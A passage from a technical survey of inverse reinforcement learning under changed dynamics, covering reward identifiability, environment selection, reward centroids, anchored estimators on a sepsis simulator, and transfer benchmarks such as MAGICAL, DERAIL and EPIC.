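and after the swap the log-odds are a − b.

Suppose the demonstrator goes left 88 percent of the time before the swap, which is a log-odds of 2. The cause could be the goal alone (a = 0, b = 2), the action alone (a = 2, b = 0), or a mixture. After the swap, a demonstrator who cares only about the goal goes left 12 percent of the time, and one who cares only about the action still goes left 88 percent of the time. If the demonstrator actually goes left 27 percent of the time, the log-odds are −1, and solving a + b = 2 and a − b = −1 gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

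Cao and colleagues generalize this. Each source gives its own version of the formula for r, with its own unknown v. The true reward is the same in both, so the two versions must be equal, which gives one equation for every state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations for 40 unknowns. The equations cannot determine a constant added to the whole reward, but they can determine everything else if the two environments differ enough in dynamics or discount factors.

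Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. The test puts the coefficients of these equations into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. For |S| states, the rank has to be 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. In all 100 random problems they tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix reached the required rank of 35. More closely related environments also worked. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the chance of a random move from 20 to 40 percent was enough.

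Some parts of a reward can't be learned from demonstrations, however many environments the expert works in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of everything the agent does. For example, we can't tell from an expert's choices whether they enjoy sunshine if none of those choices affects the weather. This matters in a new environment only if the agent can control the weather there.

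Transfer therefore requires less than full recovery of the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which holds exactly when every reward that fits the observed experts also gives an optimal policy in a particular target environment. They tested it on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. Experts from four environments with different wind patterns never determined the reward, but they were enough to find the optimal policy under a new pattern. The result was similar in a model of how a company invests when its productivity fluctuates. Experts from two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover the full reward, but any reward that fitted both also gave the right policy in a third environment with much larger fluctuations.

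### Sources that barely differ

A rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly, but real estimates have errors. Suppose that, instead of a full swap, the second environment in the example has left lead to the goal 99 percent of the time and to the pit otherwise, with the odds reversed for right. The log-odds there are a + 0.98b. Together with a + b from the original environment, this still gives two independent equations for two unknowns.

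But the two log-odds differ by only 0.02b, so an error of 0.1 in either one changes the estimate of b by 5. Errors of that size are normal even with about 950 recorded choices. When the true b is 2, an error of 5 could easily make the pit look better than the goal. With a full swap, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.05.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a worst case for this. An expert prefers one of two states. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in one source environment and a very slight effect in the other. The true reward with its sign reversed explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, and the environments pass the rank test. In a third environment, where actions strongly affect the next state,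 a planner using the reversed reward seeks out the state the expert wanted to avoid. Its loss is about 4.8, in a problem where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

They replace the rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to spaces with more dimensions. For each environment, the changes to the reward that its demonstrations could never reveal form a space. Any two of these spaces share the direction that adds a constant to the reward, so the smallest angle between them is always 0, and the useful angle is the next one, θ₂. If θ₂ is 0, some other change to the reward is invisible in both environments. If it is small, some other change is nearly invisible in both, and detecting it would take a great many demonstrations.

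Suppose a recovered reward makes both experts optimal to within a small loss ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that re-optimizing on it under any other dynamics loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. The bound covers the worst case, and with the usual entropy bonus it can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks, so it is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss. In a test on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind got stronger, θ₂ grew and the recovered rewards transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with no wind and rearranged actions.

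When all demonstrations come from one source environment, the target environment has to be similar to it. The bound for this case contains a term proportional to sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest angle between the source and the target, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term. Choosing a reward in this case is a separate problem.

Villin and colleagues used principal angles to generate their training sets, but their results show that the angle between pairs is a poor guide to transfer when there are ten sources. They aimed for a second principal angle of 45 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets, but report an average below 2 degrees. The average in the arbitrarily diverse sets was about 33 degrees. By the two-source theorem, the arbitrarily diverse sets should be better for transfer, but they were much worse. One possible explanation is that two environments can leave the same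 part of the reward undetermined, while a third determines it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that their bound may be very loose when it is applied to the best pair among more than two sources.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Rotating through ten dynamics wastes demonstrations if several of them reveal the same thing and one of them is the only source of information about some part of the reward. Villin and colleagues' active method repeats three steps:

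1. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations so far.
2. For each available dynamics, estimate how strongly the expert's behavior there would depend on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Ask for the next demonstration in the dynamics with the highest estimate.

On arbitrarily diverse sets, the method mostly chose dynamics that were either typical of the set or very different from the rest, and it reduced the loss from 19.59 to 12.63. On uniformly diverse sets, it rotated through the dynamics almost evenly, so the gain was small.

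The team proves that, after a warm-up period of rotation, the loss on the training dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. For a new target, the bound has a second term for any part of the reward that matters there but can't be learned from any of the available dynamics. Only a better set of training environments can reduce that term. The warm-up was unnecessary in practice, and using a third of the demonstrations for it raised the loss on the arbitrarily diverse sets from 12.63 to 13.63.

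Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) proposed an earlier method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate the problem with a maze that has three equally good goals and some lava squares. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so an observer who sees only one maze learns about only one goal, however many demonstrations there are. Moving the walls can force the expert to go to a different goal.

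Their method keeps a range of rewards that fit the demonstrations so far, weighted by plausibility. For each possible maze, it finds the policy that does best on average across those rewards and calculates that policy's expected loss compared with one chosen using the true reward. The expert then demonstrates in the maze where this loss is largest. Demonstrations in three mazes chosen this way revealed all three goals and the strips of lava, while demonstrations in three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals.

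Villin and colleagues included this method in their own comparison. It scored 16.52 on the arbitrarily diverse sets, between rotation and active selection, and 3.32 on the uniformly diverse ones, slightly worse than rotation. It also takes more computation because the number of policies it must compute for each choice grows with the number of rounds.

### A hundred mazes, some of them impossible

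Villin and colleagues then ran a larger maze test. Each set contained 100 mazes of 49 squares, with the same three goals in the same places but different walls. The agent earned reward by reaching a goal and waiting there. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut off every goal.

Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. The team measured this loss over the same 100 mazes available for demonstrations, so the result reflects learning speed, not performance in new mazes.

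The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze, a maximum-entropy expert with a large open area to roam moves completely at random, which shows that no square in that area is worth more than another. This is hard to learn from an expert who walks straight to a goal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information. The two claims are partly about different mazes, since an expert trapped in a corner by random walls can reveal little about the rest of the grid. But the disagreement also depends on the model of the expert. A person in a maze with no way through might search for an exit, press against the wall nearest the goal, or give up, and an algorithm that expects random wandering would misread all three as preferences. Impossible tasks may therefore be much less informative with human demonstrators.

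The guarantees also depend on other simplifications. The learner is given a simulator of every set of dynamics and a list of features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. In these experiments each combination of state and action had its own feature, which is feasible only in small problems. The learner is also given the expert's exact level of randomness, and the theory does not cover an expert with no randomness. If the level given is wrong, the bound includes an extra loss that grows with the square of the error and that more demonstrations cannot remove.

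### Several sources in continuous control

Kleine Buening and colleagues tried a version of their method on tasks too large for exact calculation. They extended AIRL to several sources by fitting one state-only reward for all of them and a separate potential for each. The tasks were a continuous maze with movable walls and three simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Every method had 50 demonstrations. Methods that used several sources could draw on 20 environments, and the test used 10 others. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

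| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments, re-optimized | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments, re-optimized | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment, re-optimized | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME, policy transferred | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Behavioral cloning, policy transferred | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

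Using several source environments helped AIRL on all three robots. In the maze, the extra environments helped only when the method selected them. More demonstrations were no substitute for more environments, because AIRL's maze score with a single source environment did not improve significantly as the number of demonstrations rose.

Even with one source, the recovered reward beat the clone on three of the four tasks, the reverse of Villin and colleagues' result. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards may be one reason. The clones may also have been weak, since they scored below a random policy on the Hopper and the HalfCheetah. The averages don't show how well they worked in the unchanged environment.

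On the Swimmer, the clone scored 130, while the policies derived from recovered rewards all scored below 70. The old swimming motion evidently still worked with a different body and different gravity, so planning again could improve little, and an imperfect reward could make the result worse. The score of 130 also means that the clone outperformed the experts trained in the changed environments. Those experts had the same amount of training as the original one, and some of them must have been well short of optimal.

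*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) varies the goal as well as the dynamics. Its simulated ant has one, two or three working legs and has to move in one of four directions. The learner sees experts for most combinations of legs and direction, and is tested on the missing ones. For example, it may see an ant with only its front left leg working move forward and sideways, and other ants move backward, and then be tested on moving the first ant backward.

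Their method, ConTraIRL, trains two networks that summarize each state. One learns to produce similar summaries for experts with the same dynamics, whatever their goal, and the other does so for experts with the same goal, whatever their dynamics. Both also take account of the phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The reward for a state is high if both summaries resemble the average expert's at the same phase:

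r = Φ_d(s)·z_d + Φ_g(s)·z_g.

Φ_d(s) and Φ_g(s) are the two summaries of the state s, and z_d and z_g are their averages over the expert's states. Because the two terms are separate, the learner can combine a z_d from one group of demonstrations with a z_g from another.

Across four simulated robots, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97 percent of the expert's return on the new combinations. An AIRL variant that treated dynamics and goal as one label reached 82 to 86 percent. SFM (successor feature matching), which imitates the expert's pattern of visited states without an explicit reward, reached 88 to 90 percent, so most of the performance did not require recovering a reward. When only the dynamics varied and the goal stayed the same, ConTraIRL did no better than TraIRL, which uses a single shared summary and was developed earlier by two of the same researchers. Both methods reached 96 to 98 percent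 in that case.

These scores depend on data from the target environment, since every method in the main tests received a fifth of the states from an expert's trajectory there. On the HalfCheetah, halving that share cut ConTraIRL's score from 95 to 53 percent. With no target states, its score fell to 4 percent, and the other methods fell to 6 percent or less. The learner had already seen every disability and every goal separately, so a new combination of the two was enough to make the source demonstrations inadequate on their own.

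The results also do not show how ConTraIRL would compare with behavioral cloning, because the demonstrations contained only states and cloning needs actions to imitate. The policies were trained in the target environment while the reward was being learned, so the experiment does not test whether the finished reward could train a new policy from scratch.

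## One recorded source and a known target: choosing and estimating the reward

Watching the expert in several environments is often impossible. A hospital may have years of treatment records from one ward and no way to send the same doctors to another. An analyst with only those records has to choose among the many rewards that fit them. Because the records are limited, even a well-defined reward is estimated with error. Two studies from 2026 each focus on one of these problems.

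### The average of the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the policy with the highest average return across the rewards that fit the demonstrations. An analyst could instead plan with any one of these rewards, which is optimistic, or prepare for the worst of them, which can be very cautious. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return on the average of those functions, called the reward centroid. Finding the policy therefore takes only one round of planning, with the centroid as the reward.

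An average over infinitely many rewards depends on how much weight each one gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even giving equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1 can favor some policies before the analyst has seen any demonstrations. For example, suppose a patient agent can settle in a room with one activity or in a room with two, and each activity has a random reward. The best of the three activities is in the second room two times out of three, so policies that go there get more weight.

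They therefore limit the values and advantages a reward produces, not the reward itself, and weight all rewards within those limits equally. This gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the source environment, but the weights can still be unequal in the target.

For a maximum-entropy expert, the centroid is the source advantage. As the last section explained, any reward that fits such an expert is the source advantage plus a shaping term with one arbitrary number v(s) per state. The limits on v(s) are symmetric around zero, so v(s) averages to 0. Lazzati and Metelli derive the centroid for three models of the expert, up to a positive scale and an added constant.

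| Model of the expert | Reward centroid |
|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | 1 for the expert's action in a visited state, 0 for other actions there, and 1 divided by the number of actions in unvisited states |
| Maximum-entropy | log π_E(a\|s) |
| Chooses with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/β), where Q\* is the optimal Q | log(π_E(a\|s) / highest π_E in that state) |

The formulas for the two random experts assume that the expert visits every state and gives every action at least some minimum probability.

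All three formulas depend on what the expert did and where, but not on what its actions led to. The centroid therefore can't distinguish an expert who wanted to reach the goal from one who liked going left. If log π_E is the reward, every state in the source, including the goal and the pit, has the same value to a maximum-entropy agent.

Fu and colleagues had already shown that this reward can fail when the dynamics change. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this but defend the reward as the choice with the smallest average error when nothing else is known about the true reward. Villin and colleagues' single-source result fits their argument. Cloning makes the same choice, and it did better than the smallest reward that fitted the data.

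### When the best plan is to copy

The three-state world shows what the centroid adds to cloning. Suppose both actions are also available in the goal and the pit, where they change nothing. The expert goes left from A to the goal, always takes the same action there, and never sees the pit. The centroid then gives a reward of 1 for going left at A, 1 per step for taking the expert's action at the goal, and 1/2 per step in the pit.

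After the swap, with γ = 0.9, going left leads to the pit and is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Going right leads to the goal and is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The planner correctly goes right, while a clone would go left.

Now suppose some of the recordings started in the pit. The pit then also gives a reward of 1 per step, so going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the planner chooses the pit. The additional recordings made the result worse, since the planner had avoided the pit only because it was unfamiliar.

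The same happens in larger problems. Once a deterministic expert's demonstrations cover every state, planning with either the centroid or the source advantages reproduces the cloned policy, unless the target adds constraints.

### Reversed arrows

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their method on a grid of 100 squares with five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put. In the target, each direction moves the agent the opposite way. One expert walks right for a few steps and stops. Its discount factor is 0.7 in the source and 0.7 or 0.95 in the target. Another expert acts partly at random, with a discount factor of 0.9 in the source and between 0.7 and 0.99 in the target.

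The cloned policy repeats the expert's actions on familiar squares and acts at random elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli call its behavior in the target "quite meaningless", whether or not the starting square changes. The cloned policy also cannot account for new constraints, such as a block of forbidden squares.

An agent that plans with the centroid returns to familiar squares and repeats the expert's actions there as far as it can. In the version for random experts, unfamiliar squares have a reward of about −14, the logarithm of the minimum probability of one in a million. The planner also avoids forbidden squares. When these separated the agent from some familiar squares, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 went to the familiar squares on its own side, and an agent with 0.99 went around the forbidden ones.

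For comparison, they planned with an arbitrary reward, built from random v(s) values between −1 and 1 and random penalties for actions the expert did not take. The resulting policy barely resembled the expert's. However, their formula draws the penalties from −0.5 to 0.5, and a negative penalty makes an action better than the expert's. If the code followed the formula, this reward almost certainly did not fit the demonstrations. The conclusion is still plausible, because random shaping that depends on the source dynamics can mislead a planner even when the penalties are correct.

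Lazzati and Metelli show the policies as drawings and report no returns under a true reward. An agent that chooses "right" and moves left is copying the expert's actions, but an expert who wanted to reach a particular square would now choose "left". The drawings therefore can't show whether the centroid's policy does what the expert wanted.

The centroid, by contrast, is easy to estimate. If the expert is deterministic, the analyst only needs recordings that together include every state the expert visits. If there are 20 such states, and the rarest appears in one in ten recordings, about 60 recordings give the exact centroid with 95 percent confidence. Any remaining loss in the target then comes from the choice of reward.

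### Settling the reward with an anchor

Hao and colleagues let the analyst choose the reward by assumption and study the resulting errors. In each state, the analyst picks an anchor action a₀ and assumes its reward is a known number g(s). These assumptions fix the one free number per state and leave exactly one reward function.

Economists have long used this device. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines sets the reward of one action to zero. In medicine, the anchor could be "no treatment". (Hao and colleagues also allow an anchor policy, whose average reward in each state the analyst declares.)

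The demonstrations then determine the reward in two steps:

q₁(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ₁ E[q₁(s′,a₀)],

r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,a₀) + g(s).

Here γ₁ is the source discount factor, and E is the average over next states in the source. The first equation computes a discounted total along a path that takes action a once and the anchor action from then on. The second compares each action with the anchor action.

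The result depends heavily on the declaration. Suppose the demonstrator goes left at A 88 percent of the time, a log-odds of 2, and has no choice to make in the goal or the pit. An analyst could use a zero anchor, which sets the reward to 0 for "right" at A and for each step in the goal or the pit. The goal and the pit are then equally good, so the preference for left can only come from a reward of 2 for the action "left" itself.

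Another analyst could use a goal anchor, which is the same as the zero anchor except that each step at the goal earns 2/9. With γ₁ = 0.9, reaching the goal from A is then worth 0.9 × 10 × 2/9 = 2. This explains the whole preference, so "left" gets a reward of 0. Both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly. After the swap, the zero anchor sends the agent into the pit and the goal anchor sends it to the goal.

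An anchor therefore selects a reward, but that reward may not be the true one. Like log π_E, the zero anchor wrongly treats the goal and the pit as equally good. Hao and colleagues do not claim that an anchor identifies the true reward. They describe their subject as the statistics of transfer after the analyst has chosen a reward.

### Estimating in two stages or all at once

In their setting, the analyst works only with logged data from the expert in the source and from some other policy in the target, and neither dataset includes rewards.

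Their two-stage estimator, which they call modular, first solves the source equation for q₁ and computes the reward. It then holds that reward fixed and solves for q₂, the value of each action in the target. A Bellman equation relates an action's value to its reward and the value of what follows. An estimate rarely satisfies this equation exactly, and the difference between the two sides is the Bellman residual. In the two-stage estimator, a residual from the source enters the reward directly and then carries into the target values.

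Their joint estimator, which they call coupled, works on both equations together. It minimizes one expression over q₁ and q₂ while maximizing it over l₁ and l₂:

(β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁,q₂)⟩.

The terms b₁ and b₂ are the source and target residuals, and l₁ and l₂ weight the penalties on them. The squared terms favor small values, and β sets how strongly this applies to q₁. Because q₁ appears in both residuals, the algorithm keeps adjusting the source estimate while it solves for the target.

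A one-number example shows why this helps. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, and training stops early at 9. The residual is 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0.1. The two-stage estimator uses 9 and passes on an error of 1. Hao and colleagues show that, near the solution, the joint estimator acts as if it added the residual divided by 1 − 0.9. Here that adds 0.1/0.1 = 1, which brings the estimate to 10. If training had stopped at 8, the residual would be 0.2 and the correction 2, which also gives 10.

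In the full problem, a matrix inverse replaces the division, and the cancellation is exact only to first order. A small source residual then affects the target through second-order terms, such as its square, which are much smaller.

The correction doesn't fix errors in the dynamics. If limited data suggest q = 1 + 0.89q, both estimators solve for 1/0.11 ≈ 9.1 instead of 10. Errors in the estimated target dynamics also remain in both. If the first stage solved its equation exactly, its residual would be zero and the two estimators would have the same first-order errors. The joint estimator also solves a larger problem from the same data, so Hao and colleagues do not claim that it is more accurate in every sample.

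### The sepsis simulator

Hao and colleagues compared the estimators on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their version has 128 patient states and 8 actions, which are the possible combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). An episode lasts 20 steps. The reward is 1 when the patient's vital signs are all normal without treatment, and −1 when at least two are abnormal. They used this reward to compute a maximum-entropy expert, which supplied the source recordings.

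Patient dynamics in the target differ slightly from those in the source. Averaged over states and actions, 1.5 percent of the transition probability moves to other next states, and the most that moves for any state and action is 2.6 percent. The discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.975. The temperature, which sets how random the best policy is, falls from 1 in the source to 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4 in the target.

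The team used between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes and always 25,000 target episodes. The policy that generated the target episodes mixed the expert's choices with random ones four to one. "No treatment" was the anchor action. The team also tested a third estimator, which starts from the two-stage solution and corrects it jointly. The table shows averages over 100 runs with 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and the other columns are mean squared errors.

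| Estimator | Regret | Target action values | Target state values | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 | 5.63 |
| Two-stage, then joint correction | 0.168 | 3.26 | 6.4 | 18.62 |
| Joint | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.7 | 4.76 |

The joint estimator cut the error in state values to about a twelfth, but it lowered regret by only 2 percent. Regret fell by about 4 percent at a temperature of 0.2 and about 1 percent at 0.4. The policies were already similar, because a choice depends on the differences between the values of actions. An estimate that is 9 too high for every treatment is a bad forecast for the patient but still ranks the treatments correctly. The joint estimator's clearest benefit is therefore in predicting how well a policy will do. It also kept its advantage in the target under a larger shift, which moved 8.8 percent of the probability on average.

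The baselines did not include a cloned policy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether recovering a reward was worthwhile. A plain clone would be at a disadvantage because it would copy the randomness of an expert with a higher temperature. A fairer baseline would always take the expert's most common action in each state. That policy might have done quite well, because the dynamics changed so little.

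The scoring also does not show whether patients in the target would benefit. Hao and colleagues score each policy by the anchored reward, which depends only on the current state and the treatment. The simulator's own outcome depends on the next state, so a reward of this form incorporates the source dynamics. The team also took the anchor from the simulator, setting g(s) to the simulator's expected outcome without treatment. In practice, an analyst would need another source for those values.

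Policies could be good even when the recovered rewards were inaccurate. The version with a joint correction had more than three times the reward error of the two-stage estimator, but slightly lower regret. Hao and colleagues attribute this error to the anchor, "no treatment". The reward of every treatment is measured relative to the anchor, so a mistake about it affects all the others. The large mistakes must have been in cases that were rare in the source data, since the error in q₁ was small when weighted by frequency. A good anchor is therefore an action whose reward the analyst knows and which the expert takes often.

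Without the penalty on the size of q₁ (β = 0), the joint estimators still produced competitive target policies, but their recovered rewards were much worse. Low regret in one target environment is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward would work in a third environment.

### Errors that more data can fix

At A, the choice between the two anchors matters more than the precision of the estimate. If the demonstrator goes left in 88 of 100 recorded choices, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.3. With the goal anchor, the estimated advantage of the goal over the pit is 2, give or take 0.3, which is easily accurate enough to send the agent right after the swap. With 10,000 choices, the standard error falls to 0.03. With the zero anchor, the agent goes into the pit however many choices the analyst records, and the joint estimator would only make the estimate of the wrong reward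 more precise.

The damage a badly chosen reward can do depends on how much the target differs from the source, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's single-source bound. In the sepsis experiment, the two were so similar that even inaccurate rewards led to good policies. After a full swap, the choice of reward matters far more than the precision of the estimate.

When the expert cannot demonstrate in any other environment, the missing information must come from a source other than the expert's choices. In medicine, for example, Hao and colleagues suggest using past records of how patients fared under standard care. The average outcome in each state then gives g(s), with standard care as the anchor policy. This works only if the recorded outcomes measure what the expert was trying to achieve.

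## Benchmarks and protocols: what a fair test of transfer requires

Each team so far designed its own test, and the tests differ in what they change, which copied policy they include and how much practice each method gets. A shared benchmark would make these choices the same for every method. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) introduced one in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, which takes all demonstrations from one setting and tests policies in several others.

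### Eight tasks and seven kinds of change

In MAGICAL, a simulated robot with a gripper drives around a flat workspace that contains colored blocks and goal regions. In the two simplest tasks, it drives into a region or pushes a block to the opposite corner. In the other six, it pushes blocks into a region of the same color, arranges blocks in a line, finds a duplicate of a given block, removes a block from a region of the wrong color, or sorts blocks into clusters, by color in one task and by shape in another.

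The team recorded 25 keyboard demonstrations per task, all from the same starting arrangement, and trained each run on a random 10 of them. The learner sees only images. A score of 0 means the robot did no better than doing nothing, and 1 means a perfect demonstration. In the line task, for example, a robot gets 1 if every block is in line, 0.5 if one is left out and 0 otherwise.

The table gives average scores over the tasks to which each change applies, with five training runs per task.

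| Test variant | What changes | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter | Positions and angles, by up to 5% of their range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Layout | Positions and angles, at random | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Color | Colors of blocks or regions | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shape | Shapes of blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| CountPlus | Number, shape, color and position of blocks | 0.08 | 0.09 |
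| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| All | Every applicable change at once | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Both methods kept about 95 percent of their original score when the dynamics changed. The clone's score on removing a wrongly colored block rose from 0.62 to 0.71, which is within the spread between runs. Toyer and colleagues describe the changes to friction and motor strength as subtle. Scores fell so little that a recovered reward would have had little lost performance to restore.

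The random layouts did far more harm, and some agents repeated the motion they had learned. Moving the blocks changes where an episode starts but leaves the effects of actions the same. The demonstrator's policy would still work, so these failures come from covariate shift rather than a change of dynamics. MAGICAL has no variant with a large change of dynamics alone.

It also has no published comparison with re-optimization. Every method ran its trained policy unchanged in the test variants, including apprenticeship learning, the one baseline with an explicit reward, which looks for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. In the driving task, apprenticeship learning scored 0.51 in the original setting, 0.47 with jitter, 0.22 with a random layout, 0.21 with new colors, 0.51 with altered dynamics and 0.09 with all changes. It never scored above 0.04 on any other task. Toyer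 and colleagues name the corner task as the one success in their text, but their tables give its score as 0.00. They suspect that the low scores were due to the features, which a network learned only from images of expert behavior.

The camera view sometimes mattered more than the learning algorithm. GAIL scored 1.00 with either of two views on the original task of driving to a colored region. In random layouts, it scored 0.71 with a view centered on the robot and 0.08 with a fixed view of the workspace. The robot-centered policy had learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works from almost anywhere. When the region changed color, however, GAIL scored 0.95 with the fixed view and 0.40 with the robot-centered one. If a copied policy and a recovered reward use different observations, a difference in their scores may therefore come from the observations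 rather than the learning methods.

### Rewards that leak through the end of an episode

All episodes of a MAGICAL task have the same length. In many older benchmarks, an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, which reveals part of the reward. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation algorithms, notes that an algorithm can solve some common tasks by learning only whether longer episodes are good or bad. It cites a result by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations.

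*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates this problem in a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them for 10 steps or end the episode early. In one version each step earns 1, so staying is best, and in the other each step earns −1, so leaving is best. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when staying was best and did worse than random when leaving was best. A third implementation did the reverse. The implementations assigned a value of 0 to the end of an episode, so a learned reward that is always positive makes the agent stay, and one that is always negative makes it leave.

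A leak of this kind can also produce false evidence of transfer. The standard simulated Hopper earns 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for speed, and the episode ends when it falls. A constant reward of 1 contains no information from the demonstrations, but training a new policy on it for a Hopper with an altered body still favors staying upright, because longer episodes earn more reward. The policy could then score well on the true reward, and the constant could be mistaken for a preference recovered from the demonstrations.

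seals, a companion set of environments, removes such clues from standard benchmarks. It gives episodes a fixed length, hides any score that appears in the observations, and adds whatever information the agent needs to compute the true reward. The imitation library now stops with an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

### Small tasks that isolate one failure

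DERAIL's other tasks each test one ability, and one of them tests transfer. An expert starts at the top of a tree, always takes action 1 and reaches the best leaf, which has a reward of 2. The learner starts in the other branch, where action 0 leads to a leaf with a reward of 1 and action 1 to a leaf with a reward of −1. Algorithms that learned a reward on states and actions did worse than random because they had learned to reward action 1 itself. Algorithms with a state-only reward avoided this mistake but performed close to random, because the demonstrations contain no information about the learner's branch. Only a method that learned from comparisons between the learner's own trajectories solved the task.

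Another task offers a safe path to a goal or a shortcut with a 50% chance of a −100 reward. The version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that scores whole paths did badly because it assumes the expert can choose a lucky outcome. A version that treats chance separately from the expert's choices did well. If a target environment were more random than the source, the first version's failure could be mistaken for the effect of an entangled reward.

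Cloning came close to the expert at reaching goals on a large grid where it had seen few of the positions, but did hardly better than random at sorting numbers and following a curve. A shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the failures, because the clones had as many recorded expert steps as the other algorithms had training steps. Freire and colleagues also found that one implementation of AIRL followed the curve almost perfectly while another did worse than random, so a published AIRL score depends partly on the implementation.

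### Comparing rewards directly

A benchmark's designers know the true reward, so they could compare it with the recovered one and avoid training a policy altogether. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, deal with this in two steps. Their measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first replaces each reward R by

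C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independently drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s by 5, it also lowers the average of R(s,A,S′) by 5, and the two changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition.

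The team tested EPIC on the maze with the moved wall. They learned several rewards in the source maze, then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes. The table shows average returns over nine runs and each reward's distance from the true reward on two sets of transitions. One set comes from a policy that moves at random, and the other mixes random movement with expert behavior.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Return, source maze | Return, changed maze |
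|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, a small distance did predict a good return in the changed maze. Mirage, which the team designed to make the measure fail, is the exception. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance was only 0.02. On the mixed set, which included the spot, the distance was 0.40.

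The AIRL rows complicate Fu and colleagues' result in the same kind of maze, where a policy re-optimized on the state-only reward scored −8.82. Here, re-optimizing on the state-only reward gave −22.7 after the wall moved and −27.3 in the source maze, although the policy trained alongside that reward had reached −5.43. The reward was unfit for training a new policy in either maze, so the low score in the changed maze is not evidence that the reward was entangled.

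EPIC also comes with a guarantee for new dynamics. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, then using π_B loses at most

16K‖R_A‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ × distance

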